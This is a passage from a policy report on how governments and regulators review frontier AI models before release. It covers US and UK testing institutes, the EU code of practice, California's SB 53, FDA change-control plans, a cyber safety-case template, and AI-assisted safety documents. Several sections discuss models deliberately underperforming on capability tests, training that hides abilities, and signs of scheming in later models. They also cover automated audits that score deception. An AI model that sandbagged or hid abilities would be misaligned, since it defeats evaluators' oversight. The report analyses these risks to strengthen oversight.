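In September, the White House asked OpenAI and Anthropic not to share new models with Britain's AISI until American agencies had tested them. An official told Politico that the aim was to secure US systems before partners received the models (Stan, 2026, *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests*). Anthropic had already withheld Mythos 5.1 from AISI and had made it available only to a group of American organisations. Kelly notes that both companies released new models on September 22, two days before Politico reported the request.

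If the US review took the full 30 days and the British review then took eight, as AISI's did with Opus 4.5, testing would take 38 days, compared with 30 if the reviews ran in parallel. A developer unwilling to wait that long would probably cut the British review because the rule puts it second, even if the developer had been willing to give the testers access.

That could mean missing real problems. According to Transformer, the system cards for GPT-5.6 and for Mythos and Fable list several weaknesses that AISI found and none that CAISI found. CAISI does some of its work in classified settings and may report its findings privately, so the comparison is not quite fair to it. The difference is still a reason to let both bodies test at the same time.

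The dispute was short. *US reverses course on Britain's testing of AI models* (The Straits Times, 2026) cites an October 11 Telegraph report that the administration had reversed its request and that developers could again give AISI early access. AISI's access had always been voluntary, so the reversal let developers share their models but did not require them to.

### The capacity of government testers

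CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations by May 5, 2026, including some of unreleased models, according to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*. That day it announced agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI, adding to its existing agreements. Developers often give CAISI versions of their models with weaker safeguards or none, so it can test what the models can do when safeguards don't block dangerous requests.

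The government created CAISI in 2023, under another name. Its 40 evaluations over roughly two and a half years average about 16 a year. In 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic alone were making main releases at a rate of about 21 a year. CAISI has probably sped up since its early days, but it also tests models from other companies and from China, and its evaluations can range from quick checks to long studies.

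Congress allocates the US center $10 million a year, about an eighth of what its British counterpart, AISI, gets, according to ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety are reporting* (2026). Transformer and IFP both put the center's 2026 funding at about $15 million, which includes part of a federal loan. Transformer also reports that AISI has more than three times as many staff. IFP estimates the full cost of a technical employee at about $350,000 a year. At that rate, $15 million would pay for about 43 people if none of it went to computing or outside contractors.

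IFP also estimated what the centre would need to carry out its present duties:

| Item | Annual cost |
|---|---|
| Funding in 2026 | About $15 million |
| A minimal version of the centre | $26 million |
| The president's request for 2027 | $27 million |
| A fully equipped centre | $84 million |

Of the $84 million, $13.7 million would go to monitoring AI and running evaluations, and $24.6 million to developing tests and standards. IFP expects the centre's tests to last for many years. That seems optimistic for frontier models, because a test no longer distinguishes between models once they all pass it.

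The centre's funding has been slow to increase. According to FedScoop, Representative Jay Obernolte proposed an amendment to raise it to $100 million but withdrew the amendment, saying nobody could yet know exactly what the centre would need. A bill in Congress would allow $20 million.

The centre has also lost two directors. The first lost the job within days of his appointment in April, and his successor resigned after a few months. Transformer reported that in June the administration stopped the centre from publishing its assessments. The administration later renamed it the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, and in October Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026) described plans for three senior officials to report to White House offices. Critics told ABC News that findings might be softened for political reasons or to please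 the industry. Others thought that being closer to the president could bring the centre more influence and money. Its tests had little influence in June, so more could help, but without published reports it would be hard to tell whether decisions followed the evidence.

### The White House accord

On September 29, six companies signed a voluntary accord with Trump. *AISN #83* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) lists them as OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia. The companies promised internal controls, audits and board oversight, according to *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026). *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* (Duball) reports that the audits are supposed to be independent.

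An auditor can examine a company's controls at any time, so an audit need not delay a model's release. It could also reduce later work if reviewers of each new model could rely on a recent check of the company's security and monitoring. But ABC News reported in November that the administration had not said how it would check whether the companies kept their promises. Ten days after the accord, Trump's AI task force said developers must report security incidents involving their models, according to The Straits Times. Reviewers could use these reports to decide what to look for in the next model, though the reports arrive too late to help with the model involved.

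### The EU code of practice

The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, is a voluntary way for developers to show that they comply with the AI Act. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed it, xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, and Meta refused. The safety chapter applies to the most capable models, which the Act treats as posing systemic risk.

Before putting such a model on the market, the developer must assess its risks and write a Safety and Security Model Report. The report must explain why the remaining risk is acceptable and under what conditions that explanation would no longer hold. The report is therefore much closer to a safety case than anything in the American order.

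The European Commission's AI Office must receive the report by the time the model goes on the market. The developer can deliver the full version up to 15 business days (three weeks) late if it is acting in good faith and immediately sends an interim report with its main reasoning. Anthropic's median release interval in 2026 was 23 days, so a full report delivered on the last permitted day could arrive two days before the next model.

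The code also normally requires developers to have independent external evaluators test the model. It gives 20 business days, the same figure as in AEF-1, as an example of adequate time for most risks and testing methods. This is not a strict minimum, so a developer can argue that a simpler test needs less time. A developer can also go without external evaluators if it searched early and found nobody qualified.

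#### Models similar to ones already assessed

If a model is "similarly safe or safer" than one that has already gone through the full process, the code requires less work and no external evaluators. The developer has to show that the new model creates no materially different risk scenarios, that it scores at most negligibly higher on relevant benchmarks, and that no known difference between the models is likely to increase the risk.

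This resembles how Anthropic carried its conclusions over from Opus 5.5 to Sonnet 5.5, but the code compares the models separately for each risk. For instance, if Haiku 5.5's RNA predictions counted as relevant to biological weapons, Anthropic could not use the larger Opus 5 as the reference for that risk, because Haiku did better on those predictions.

The rule saves the most time on smaller and cheaper models. A developer's most capable new model will usually score higher than its predecessor on at least one relevant measure, so it will need the full assessment.

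#### When a report needs updating

A developer must update its report if it has reason to think that its argument for accepting the risk no longer holds. The code's examples include:

- The model's abilities or behaviour change materially, for instance through further training, new tools or more computing power per answer.
- People start to use the model, or build it into other products, in materially different ways.
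- The model, or a similar one, is involved in a serious incident or near miss.
- New findings show that the original tests were misleading.

If the developer plans the change itself, it must finish the new assessment and update the report before the changed model goes on the market. If something else triggers the update, it has a reasonable time to do this. It must send the AI Office the updated report within five business days of finalising it. The rule for planned changes would have applied to a redesign like the one Boeing made to MCAS.

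Developers also have to update the report on their most capable models at least every six months. They can skip the update if a model has not changed, or if they will release a more capable one within a month. A company that replaces its best model every few months might never have to write an update, because a new report would come first.

### California's SB 53

California's SB 53, which took effect in January 2026, requires developers of frontier models to publish a transparency report before or when they release a new or substantially modified model. Large developers must include summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk and explain the extent to which outside evaluators were involved. They must also publish a general safety framework, review it every year, and publish any material change, with reasons, within 30 days.

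Large developers send the state's Office of Emergency Services summaries of the risks from models they use internally, every three months or on another reasonable schedule. Developers must report critical safety incidents within 15 days, or within 24 hours if there is imminent danger of death or serious injury. The state can seek penalties of up to $1 million per violation, but it has no period in which to review a model before release.

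### Access for testing and power to delay

| Arrangement | What the reviewer gets | When | Power over the release |
|---|---|---|---|
| US order | The model, if the developer agrees | Up to 30 days before trusted partners | None under the order |
| EU code and AI Act | A written argument and test results | By release, or up to 15 business days later with an interim report | The Commission can restrict or withdraw a model |
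| SB 53 | A public report | By release | None before release, but fines for breaking the law |

US testers can run experiments on a model and find abilities that the developer missed, but they have no written case to compare their results with. The EU's AI Office receives the written case but isn't guaranteed time to review it before the model is public. If the office started at release and took 21 days, as METR did with the Opus 4.6 report, it would finish too late to affect any copies that people had already downloaded. A full review before release would require both the model and the written case.

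The Commission's powers come from the AI Act, not the code. Since August 2026, it has been able to demand information, evaluate a model itself, fine a developer, and require it to restrict, withdraw or recall a model. These powers are stronger than anything in the American order, but the Commission has to decide to use them. If reviewers are overloaded, a frontier model is released with less scrutiny, whereas a British offshore platform is delayed because it cannot start operating until the regulator accepts its safety case.

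A government can delay a model without a formal veto, as happened with GPT-5.6. OpenAI could not have known in advance how long the delay would last or what it had to show to end it. A legal power with a published deadline and criteria might delay a model for more than 13 days and still be easier for a developer to plan around.

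## Agreeing the plan in advance: medical software and templates for frontier models

With a published deadline, a developer knows when it will get an answer. If the developer and the reviewer also agree on the tests and pass marks before the model exists, they have less to argue about when the results arrive. Companies that sell AI-enabled medical devices in the United States can already make this kind of agreement with their regulator, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA). Researchers have also written outlines of safety cases that frontier developers could use in a similar way.

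### How FDA approves changes before companies make them

A company normally has to apply to FDA again if it changes a medical device in a way that could significantly affect the device's safety or effectiveness. This is awkward for AI software, which companies improve by retraining on new data. FDA took a median of 142 days to clear AI-enabled devices in 2025, according to the consultancy Innolitics' *2025 Year in Review*. Contemporary Pediatrics' *Pediatric AI devices remain rare, face longer FDA review* (2026) gives a median of 134 days for devices not labelled for children. A company that improved its software every three months would still be waiting for a decision on one version when the next was ready.

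In 2019, FDA suggested letting a company submit a predetermined change control plan (PCCP) along with its device, and Congress wrote this into law in December 2022 as section 515C of the Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act. The plan states which later changes the company may make without new approval and which tests those changes must pass. FDA reviews the plan and the device together.

FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2024) divides a plan into three parts, which FDA's 2025 version keeps:

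- The description of modifications lists each planned change, such as retraining the software to give fewer false alarms. FDA recommends a limited number of specific changes.
- The modification protocol explains how the company will collect data, retrain the software, test it and deliver the update. It includes the pass marks.
- The impact assessment weighs the benefits and risks of each change, alone and in combination with the others, and explains how the tests will keep the device safe.

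If a new version fails a test, the company should record the failure and drop the change. It can retest only if it finds that the cause was unrelated to the plan. The company therefore can't lower the pass mark after seeing the result. It can ask to change the plan, but FDA expects this to usually require a new application.

The guidance is not binding, but under the law behind it, a company that makes a significant change outside its plan without permission could be selling the device illegally. FDA can then seek to seize the product or stop its sale.

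### What falls outside a plan

The device has to keep its intended use. FDA illustrates the boundary with invented devices, four of which appear here.

| Device | Change the plan allows | Change that needs a new application |
|---|---|---|
| Intensive care monitor | Retraining to reduce false alarms | Claiming that the software can now predict a crisis before it starts |
| Skin lesion software for doctors | Running on two more smartphones with good enough cameras | Using a heat-sensing camera, or selling the software to patients |
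| Software that recommends ventilator settings | Retraining for patients with a particular condition | The same retraining, tested against a different reference standard |
| Software that checks feeding tubes on X-rays | Higher sensitivity and support for more X-ray machines | Detecting collapsed lungs as well |

In the ventilator example, the company retrained the software as set out in the plan but could not follow the agreed test method, so it needed a new application.

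The intensive care monitor is the example closest to a frontier model. The company retrained the software to improve one ability and found that it had gained another. The company wanted to advertise the new ability, so it had a reason to tell FDA. A frontier developer has no such reason to report that its model has become better at designing toxins, and people can use that ability whether or not the developer reports it.

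*Regulatory and scientific frameworks for AI-driven biosensor technologies in antimicrobial resistance monitoring* notes that a plan does not permit "unrestricted model replacement". Many frontier releases replace the whole model, so a plan that follows the medical rules would not cover them.

### Fibresolve: an update under a plan

Some plans allow fairly large changes. Fibresolve is software that analyses chest scans to help doctors diagnose idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis, a disease that scars the lungs. The FDA authorised the first version in 2024. Its developer then built a second version under the plan, which added another AI model and used the patient's age, sex and lung capacity as well as the scan.

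*Paired Validation of a Multimodal Vision-Transformer System* (Tahamtani-Omran, Kalra and colleagues, 2026) compared the two versions on the same 300 patients. The company had set the main condition in advance, which was that the new version must not be more than ten percentage points worse than the old one.

| Measure | Version 1 | Version 2 | Difference (95% range), in points |
|---|---|---|---|
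| Patients with the disease correctly identified | 41.0% | 44.6% | +3.6 (−1.2 to +9.1) |
| Patients without it correctly ruled out | 86.6% | 88.0% | +1.4 (−0.5 to +3.7) |

The new version easily passed the plan's test, which required evidence only that the software had not become much worse. It identified three more of the 83 patients with the disease than the old version did, an improvement that may be due to chance. The maker's staff helped write the study.

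Ten points is a generous margin, and small losses could add up. If a company compared each version only with the one before, four updates that each lost three points would make the software 12 points worse. FDA therefore recommends testing each new version against the original and the previous version. Comparing the 737 with its 1967 design in a similar way might have drawn more attention to how much it had changed.

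### How many devices have a plan

Dabek, Bourgeois and colleagues found predetermined change control plans for 43 (5.4%) of 794 AI-enabled devices that FDA authorised from 2023 to 2025 (*Use and Public Reporting of Predetermined Change Control Plans*, 2026, as reported in Eglovitch's *Study finds low PCCP utilization among AI-enabled devices*, 2026).

Other counts are higher. *Machine Learning-Enabled Medical Devices Authorized by the US Food and Drug Administration* found plans for 28 of 168 devices in 2024 (16.7%), and Innolitics found 30 among 295 in 2025 (10%). That is 58 plans in two years, more than Dabek and colleagues found in three, so the studies probably used different sources or definitions. Most companies don't use a plan by any of these counts.

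Dabek and colleagues call this a possible missed opportunity and say the barriers have not yet been identified. One barrier may be that a company has to know its next few changes well enough to describe them and write tests. Frontier developers would probably find this harder, since they often learn what a model can do only after training it.

The EU's AI Act has a similar exemption. A company can avoid a new assessment for changes it defined during the first one, but *Governing medical AI under the EU AI Act* points out that the law does not specify how detailed the definition must be.

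### Agreeing on a drug trial before it starts

Drug companies can also ask FDA for a special protocol assessment, in which the company and the agency try to agree on a study's design and size before there are any results, according to FDA's *Special Protocol Assessment Guidance for Industry* (2018). An earlier version, FDA's *Special Protocol Assessment Guidance*, set a goal of evaluating each request within 45 days. It covered animal studies of cancer risk, tests of how well the final product keeps, and the late-stage trials that provide the main evidence that a drug works.

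If FDA does not agree with the design, the company can start the trial anyway, postpone it and respond in writing, or ask for a meeting. Once FDA agrees, it can withdraw only because of a "substantial scientific issue" essential to judging the drug's safety or effectiveness. CenterWatch's *FDA Releases Final Guidance for Special Protocol Assessments* reports that FDA had withdrawn fewer than 1% of more than 1,000 agreements since 1997. Companies still worry about late reversals, and FDA Law Blog's *FDA Revises Guidance on Special Protocol Assessments, Attempts to Reduce Uncertainty* argues that each reversal makes the process less valuable.

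Forty-five days is almost twice Anthropic's median release interval in 2026. But the assessment happens before the trial, so a frontier developer could get its test plan assessed while the model was still training. Before release, the developer would then only have to run the tests and have the results checked. As with a drug, agreement on the test plan would not guarantee approval, because the model could still fail.

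### The cyber inability template, claim by claim

An argument template is a reusable outline of a safety case. The claims stay the same, and the developer fills in new evidence for each model. The cyber safety case by Goemans and colleagues is a template for an argument from inability. Its full chain of claims runs as follows:

1. **Overall risk.** The model poses no unacceptable cyber risk in the way the developer plans to release it. Someone else has to decide what is acceptable. Goemans and colleagues state this limit in words because they think nobody can yet measure the risk reliably as a number.
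2. **Known and new kinds of attack.** The developer can test for known kinds of attack, but it can't list new ones in advance. For those it relies on monitoring, a procedure for revising the case and another for taking the model offline in an emergency. Harm might spread before the developer notices, and the developer has strong commercial reasons not to switch off its model.
3. **Attack scenarios.** Each scenario combines an attacker, a method and a target. The developer tests the easiest dangerous scenarios, on the assumption that a model that can't help with those won't help with harder ones. Governments keep some methods of attack secret, so the developer may need their help to choose.
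4. **Exercises.** One set of capture-the-flag exercises tests whether the model can find software flaws, and another tests whether it can exploit them.
5. **Suitable exercises and pass marks.** Experiments with people, or expert judgement, show that the exercises predict real ability. The scores may still mislead, because skills that look harmless separately can be dangerous together.
6. **Test settings.** The developer can test the model working alone, with help from a tester, or in the hands of people who resemble the attacker.
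7. **Results.** The model scores below the pass mark in every setting, and an independent reviewer finds no serious errors in the tests.
8. **Full ability.** The testers tried hard enough, and the model did not deliberately underperform. Further training on similar exercises helps to check both, but a hostile government might have better training data than the testers.

### The template filled in for an invented model

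Goemans and colleagues give no numerical pass marks, so all the numbers in this example are invented. A developer is training Model X and plans to offer it only through its own servers. During training, the developer recruits two groups to attempt the exercises using only internet search. Technical non-experts, such as data analysts who know little about security, solve 15% of the exercises, and apprentices with one to three years of security experience solve 40%.

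The developer and the reviewer set the pass mark at 30%, ten points below the apprentices' score, to allow for better prompts and tools that people might discover after the release.

| Claim | Entry for Model X | Can they settle it before training ends? |
|---|---|---|
| Overall risk | No unacceptable cyber risk from use through the developer's servers | Yes |
| New kinds of attack | Weekly threat reports, ten days to revise the case, four hours to take the model offline | The procedures, but not whether they work |
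| Attack scenarios | A technical non-expert attacks critical infrastructure, plus two other scenarios | Yes, unless the model turns out to have unexpected abilities |
| Exercises | 200 on finding flaws and 200 on exploiting them | Yes |
| Pass mark | Below 30% on each set | Yes |
| Test settings | Model alone, model with hints from a tester, and 40 non-experts using the model | Yes |
| Results | Alone: 21% and 24%. With hints: 25% and 28%. Non-experts: 27% and 33% | No |
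| Enough effort | Testers stop after two rounds in a row that each add less than one point | The stopping rule, but not the outcome |
| No deliberate underperformance | Further training leaves both scores below 30% | The method, but not the outcome |

The developer and the reviewer can settle five of the nine rows, and part of three more, before training ends. The remaining row, the results, has to wait until then. The study with 40 non-experts will probably take longest, though the developer can recruit the participants early.

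The number of exercises matters as much as the pass mark. If a model solves a share p of N exercises, the 95% range for its true score is roughly

p ± 1.96 × √(p(1 − p)/N)

A score of 30% on 200 exercises gives a range of 24% to 36%, which is below the apprentices' 40%. With only 40 exercises, the range would be 16% to 44%, and the model might really be as good as an apprentice. The developer and the reviewer can do this calculation before they have a model to test.

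Model X passes when it works alone and when a tester gives it hints. But the non-experts who used it solved 33% of the exploitation exercises, three points over the limit. The developer could argue that three points is within the margin of error, or that the exercises were too easy. To prevent these arguments, the plan states what happens at each level.

| Highest score | Consequence |
|---|---|
| Below 30% | The developer can release the model once the reviewer has checked the results |
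| 30% or more, but below 40% | Only vetted customers get the model until the reviewer completes a full review |
| 40% or more | The inability argument fails, and the developer needs an accepted safety case based on safeguards |
| Tests unfinished on the planned release date | The release waits |

Model X therefore goes to vetted customers first. Without the last row, a developer in a hurry could release the model before the slowest test was complete.

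### How much waiting a plan saves

In the earlier illustration, a full review took six weeks and a new model arrived every four weeks. Suppose the reviewer spends four of those six weeks on the argument, the exercises and the pass marks, and two on the results. If the reviewer does the first four weeks of work during training, the review delays the release by two weeks instead of six.

The reviewer's total work falls only if it can use the same plan for several models. If a plan lasts for k models, the average review takes

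4/k + 2 weeks per model

One team can keep up with a release every four weeks if k is at least 2. If the developer needed a new plan for every model, each release would still come sooner, but the team would fall behind as before.

### What frontier developers have set in advance so far

By December 2025, twelve AI developers had published safety policies. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) finds that nine of the policies set capability thresholds, nine state conditions for halting a release and eight state conditions for halting development. Like a device company with a change plan, these developers describe a danger and a response before they test the model. But they can set and change the thresholds on their own, whereas a device company needs FDA's agreement.

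Many of the thresholds are also vague, and *Towards Frontier Safety Policies 'Plus'* (Pistillo, 2025) collects criticism that this keeps them from triggering safety measures reliably. For instance, people could reasonably disagree about what "meaningfully improved assistance" with weapons meant in OpenAI's first Preparedness Framework. Pistillo, who works at Apollo Research, wants standards bodies to define the smaller abilities that lead up to a dangerous one, and developers to commit to writing safety cases at set milestones during development and deployment.

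Recent rules go partway towards advance agreement. The EU's 2025 code of practice requires developers to define measurable risk levels, including at least one that the model has not yet reached, so they have to describe a more dangerous model before they build one. California's SB 53 requires large developers to publish how they define and assess their thresholds. Both still let developers write their own thresholds. Under the US order, the government sets the hacking tests, but a model doesn't have to pass them before release.

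Fibresolve's plan went further than any of these, because a regulator authorised it before the company built the new version. But Fibresolve is used to answer one question about one disease, so its tests are much easier to specify than tests of a general-purpose model.

### What fixed plans prevent

Agreeing the plan in advance may help mainly by making people settle awkward choices before they know which answer suits them. METR's estimate of GPT-5.6 Sol's time horizon depended heavily on how METR counted cheating, and a plan could have fixed the counting rule beforehand. A plan could also have settled how Anthropic should treat the changed answers in its staff survey about Opus 4.6.

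An argument can have precise pass marks and still be unsound. Buhl and colleagues also sketched an inability argument with capability limits, but did not claim it would be sufficient even for near-future models.

### New abilities

A plan covers only the dangers its writers thought of. Goemans and colleagues acknowledge that developers often can't tell whether they have identified every relevant scenario, and they call this kind of uncertainty perhaps the core challenge for frontier safety cases. Pistillo gives the example of OpenAI's first Preparedness Framework, published in December 2023, when GPT-4 was the company's latest public model. The framework did not cover scheming, in which a model covertly pursues goals of its own, and later models showed signs of it.

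The reviewer could reserve some testing time for open-ended exploration, with no fixed exercises or pass marks. If a plan saved four weeks of argument, the reviewer could spend one of them exploring and still finish sooner. The plan would also need to require a full review if the model showed a dangerous new ability. Otherwise the developer could object that its model had passed every agreed test.

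### Training for the test

A developer making an inability argument wants its model to score low on the exercises. If the developer knows them in advance, it could train the model to refuse or fail them without removing the underlying ability, which users might later find a way to bring out. This could happen unintentionally, for example if staff trained the model to refuse requests that happened to resemble the exercises.

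One answer is for the reviewer to keep some exercises secret. Suppose a model solves 20% of 200 exercises the developer has seen and 35% of 100 equally difficult exercises the developer hasn't seen. A gap this large would arise by chance less than 1% of the time, so the reviewer would have good reason to distrust the lower score. FDA likewise asks device companies to keep test data away from the people who train the software, and to explain how they will prevent bias if they reuse the same data.

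Secret exercises become less useful with repeated use, because each time the developer learns its model's score on them, it learns a little about what they contain. The reviewer therefore has to keep writing new ones. Training the model further is another check, since a few solved examples may be enough to bring back an ability that the model had only learned to hide.

### When the model exceeds the threshold

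Once a model exceeds the threshold, as GPT-6 Astra did in hacking, the developer needs a different argument. Goemans and colleagues mention an argument from safeguards and an argument that the model would behave well even though it could cause harm.

If a developer's model can raise a non-expert to the level of an apprentice, filling in the same template again with a more skilled attacker would change the criterion after the result is known. The developer could test whether the model also raises an apprentice to the level of an experienced professional, but the easier attack would still be possible.

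A better approach is to prepare the next argument before the current one fails. If three successive models score 18%, 22% and 26%, the next may well reach the 30% limit. With a release every four weeks, the developer would have about a month to write a case based on safeguards, which is probably too little. The plan could require the developer to start when scores reach 20%.

### Expiry dates and triggers for full review

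An expiry date forces the developer and the reviewer to reconsider a plan even if nothing seems to have gone wrong. A plan for frontier models might last six months or three models, whichever came first. It would expire after about three months at Anthropic's average pace in 2026, and after almost six months at OpenAI's median interval of 56 days.

Some events should end a plan early and start a full review:

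- The model scores above the pass mark.
- Testers find a dangerous ability that the plan does not cover.
- The model does much better on secret exercises than on known ones.
- The developer changes its training method or gives the model powerful new tools.
- Someone uses the model, or a similar one, in a serious attack.

The reviewer also needs to be able to withdraw from an agreement if it learns that a test in it was flawed. FDA's rule for drug trials is a reasonable model, because it protects companies if the agency changes its mind, but not if new scientific evidence emerges. Reviewers of frontier models would probably have to withdraw from more than 1% of agreements, because the science of testing these models is much less settled.

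Every full review uses up some of the time the plan saved. If a plan lasts for three models, the average review takes 3.3 weeks, and each full review adds the four weeks needed to go through the argument again. If a share q of releases leads to a full review, one team can keep up with a release every four weeks only if 3.3 + 4q is at most 4, which allows a full review for about one release in six. Frontier models gained abilities so quickly in 2026 that the triggers listed here would probably have led to more full reviews than that.

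## Using AI to write and check safety documents

Agreeing a plan in advance moves work out of the weeks before a release, but someone still has to do it. Developers, laboratories and regulators have begun giving some of this work to AI. Most published trials cover drafting, where the time saved is easy to measure, and few have timed a complete review.

### Drafting licensing documents

The US Department of Energy (2026) announced in March that an AI tool had produced a 208-page part of a reactor licence application in one day. A team usually needs four to six weeks for the same job. The tool, made by Everstar, converted an existing safety analysis of a generic gas-cooled reactor into the form the Nuclear Regulatory Commission expects. It also listed information that the application still lacked.

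An expert then checked the document for accuracy, consistency and missing information. According to Nuclear News' *The DOE's plan for AI in NRC licensing* (2026), the expert called it "consistent with what would be expected of a Revision 0 document", meaning a first draft. The department did not say how long this check took. If it took a working week, the whole job took six working days instead of 20 to 30, which is 70 to 80% less time.

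*Evaluation of AI-Enabled Digital Documented Safety Analysis* (Sinha Roy, Sandhu and colleagues, 2026) describes another pilot, in which a Microsoft tool based on an older model, GPT-4o, wrote one chapter of a safety analysis for a hypothetical reactor at Idaho National Laboratory. Nuclear safety analysts read the chapter and estimated that starting from it would take about half as long as writing by hand, but nobody timed them working from it.

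The analysts also found serious errors. The tool described boric acid control and emergency core cooling, which belong to other types of reactor, and gave a power of 600 megawatts for a reactor in a facility that can host reactors of up to 20 megawatts. In a separate test on one section, it gave the containment building's leak limit as 10,500 cubic centimetres per second, when the design document said 5,500. A wrong number looks as plausible as the right one, so a reviewer has to check every figure against its source.

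Newer models did better on that section. On a scale from 1 to 5, the tool averaged 2.5, GPT-5.2 averaged 3.3 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored 5. Both newer models gave the correct leak limit. Sonnet 4.6 also cited a document and section for each technical detail, which would save a reviewer a lot of searching. One section is a small sample, but GPT-4o's error rate is clearly a poor guide to what models can do now. In March, though, Idaho National Laboratory (2026) saw a gap between what language models could do and what it wanted from them in drafting changes to existing reactor licences.

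Both pilots started from engineering documents that people had already produced. Suppose a developer spends four weeks building a safety case for a frontier model, three on experiments and one on writing. Halving the writing time would cut the total to three and a half weeks. Even if the writing took no time, the safety case would still take three weeks unless the experiments also got faster.

Fast drafting could also separate the people who run a system from its safety case, as happened with the Nimrod. The team that used the Microsoft tool included no nuclear safety specialists. That shows how much the tool can do, but also that a company could now produce a convincing safety document without anyone there thinking through the hazards.

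### Finding gaps in an argument

Researchers have tested language models on assurance cases, which include safety cases and similar arguments about security or reliability. *Automating Quality Assessment with NLP of LLM-Generated Defeaters* (2026) reports that GPT-4 had moderate success at writing safety cases in 2023, and that a 2025 comparison found AI-written cases "relatively good" but not good enough to certify critical systems without human help. By August 2026 researchers were trying the method in industry, and *An Agentic RAG and Evaluation Framework for Assurance Case Generation* (2026) describes AI agents that write cases for the EU's Cyber Resilience Act.

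A model can also look for defeaters, which are ways an argument could fail. *CoDefeater* (2024) tested this on two cases. *LLMs as Judges* (Yu, Sivakumar and colleagues, 2025) gives the most detailed results on review. It had four models review four assurance cases, including one for an infusion pump and one for Baidu's driverless cars. With four review criteria, three prompt styles and five repeats, this produced 960 reviews, which a human assessor scored from 1 (best) to 5. The table shows average scores for prompts that included step-by-step instructions and an example.

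| Model | Informative | Coherent | Useful |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 1.2 | 1.9 | 2.7 |
| GPT-4.1 | 1.3 | 2.2 | 3.1 |
| GPT-4o | 1.5 | 2.8 | 3.1 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 1.5 | 2.5 | 3.6 |

The models wrote detailed comments, but many were of limited use. DeepSeek-R1 correctly identified that the infusion pump case gave no evidence for one claim about overdoses. Gemini 2.0 Flash confused that claim with another that had the same label, and reported that both lacked evidence when only one did. The models also missed some claims openly marked as unfinished, the same kind of gap that Nimrod's reviewers overlooked.

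The four models hardly agreed about the quality of the cases. Yu and colleagues measured agreement with Fleiss' kappa, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for the agreement expected by chance. Kappa was below zero in nine of twelve comparisons and never above 0.15. The measure is somewhat harsh here, because most ratings fell in a narrow range and it counts a 2 and a 3 as full disagreement. Still, a developer would have learned little from asking only one of these models for a verdict.

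All four models are old by the standards of late 2026, and current ones would probably do better. But even for newer models, the scores would measure only whether comments made sense to the assessor, so a model could score well while missing the most serious flaw.

Even imperfect comments from an AI model could save a round of review if the developer gets them before submitting the case. In an hour, a model might well have caught the unclear explanations that Anthropic fixed in its Opus 4.6 report after METR's review, but it could not have supplied the missing experiments.

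### Proofs about ordinary software

AI has saved far more time on one type of evidence, mathematical proof that a program has a certain property. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) describes how Claude proved security properties of 123 open-source libraries in a project with the company Theorem. Proofs like these used to take experts years. The best-known, for the seL4 operating system kernel, took 20 person-years.

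The project began with fuzz tests, which feed a program many unusual inputs to see whether it crashes. OpenNET's *Аnthropic развивает технику для формальной верификации существующего ПО при помощи AI* (2026) reports that the team automatically turned existing fuzz tests into precise statements for Claude to prove. A fuzz test can try billions of inputs, but a proof covers every input up to the stated size. Claude wrote about 180 million lines of proof and found and fixed hundreds of bugs that the fuzz tests had missed.

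The comparison with seL4 exaggerates the speed-up, because the seL4 proof shows that the kernel does what its specification says, while most of Claude's proofs show only that a program does not crash. A program that never crashes can still give wrong answers. According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026), the no-crash proofs cover 239 entry points to the libraries and apply to inputs under 64 megabytes on a simplified model of the computer.

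Proofs save review time as well as build time. A small program called a proof checker accepts or rejects each step, so it doesn't matter if the AI made things up while writing the proof (Kleppmann, 2025, *Prediction*). People only have to check what the proof claims and what it assumes. *AlphaProof Code* (Chaudhuri, Ferraiuolo and colleagues, 2026) used AI agents at Google DeepMind to prove security properties of the code behind the messaging app Signal. The agents wrote about 6.5 million lines of proof, which rest on about 26,000 lines of specifications and machine descriptions that people have to trust. At 200 lines an hour, one person could read those 26,000 lines in 130 hours, but reading the proofs would take 32,500 hours, or roughly 18 working years.

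If the specification is wrong, the checker will accept a proof of the wrong thing. *The proof is in the spec* (Tolmach and Klaus, 2026) argues that specification and modelling have become the bottleneck now that proofs are easy to produce. Tolmach and Klaus work for a company that sells verification services, but the Signal figures support their argument.

### Why the method does not carry over to a model's behaviour

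The code that runs a frontier model mostly multiplies and adds numbers, and AI could probably prove that the code does so correctly. But such a proof would establish almost nothing about what the model writes, which depends on billions of weights set by training.

To prove something about a model's behaviour, a developer would first have to state it exactly. Some software properties can be stated this way, such as "this program never reads memory it does not own", but "this model does not help a novice attack a power station" is not exact, because the same explanation of a software flaw can help an attacker or an engineer trying to fix it.

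Even an exact statement would be extremely hard to prove. Programmers build software from parts with known purposes, and a proof can deal with the parts one at a time. Training does not produce parts like that. In a simple kind of neural network, each unit is either on or off for a given input, and in the worst case an exact proof has to consider every combination. N units have up to 2^N combinations, so 100 units can give about 10^30. Researchers have proved useful facts about small networks, such as that slight changes to an image will not alter how the network labels it. Frontier models are far larger, and the questions about them are much vaguer.

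Proofs could still support the parts of a safety case that concern ordinary software, such as the system that protects the model's weights from theft or the sandbox that isolates the model during tests. If the software changes, AI can repair the proof, and people need to check again only if the specification or assumptions have changed. But a proof about a sandbox assumes that staff have set up the sandbox correctly, so it would not have prevented the incidents at Anthropic in which models had unintended internet access.

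### Automated audits

Evidence about a model's behaviour still comes from tests, and AI now runs many of them. In 2025, OpenAI cited automation to explain its shorter testing periods. Anthropic's 2026 system cards report automated behavioural audits, in which one model invents a situation, plays the user and simulates tool results while the model under test responds. Another model scores the conversation for signs of deception, misuse or other bad behaviour. People then read a selection of the conversations.

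Suppose an audit produces 10,000 conversations and the model misbehaves in 40 of them, or 0.4%, the rate that MindStudio reported for GPT-6 Astra in simulated hacking. If the scoring model catches 90% of these and wrongly flags 1% of the rest, it flags 36 real cases and about 100 false ones. At ten minutes per conversation, reading the flagged ones would take people about 23 hours, compared with almost 1,700 hours for all 10,000.

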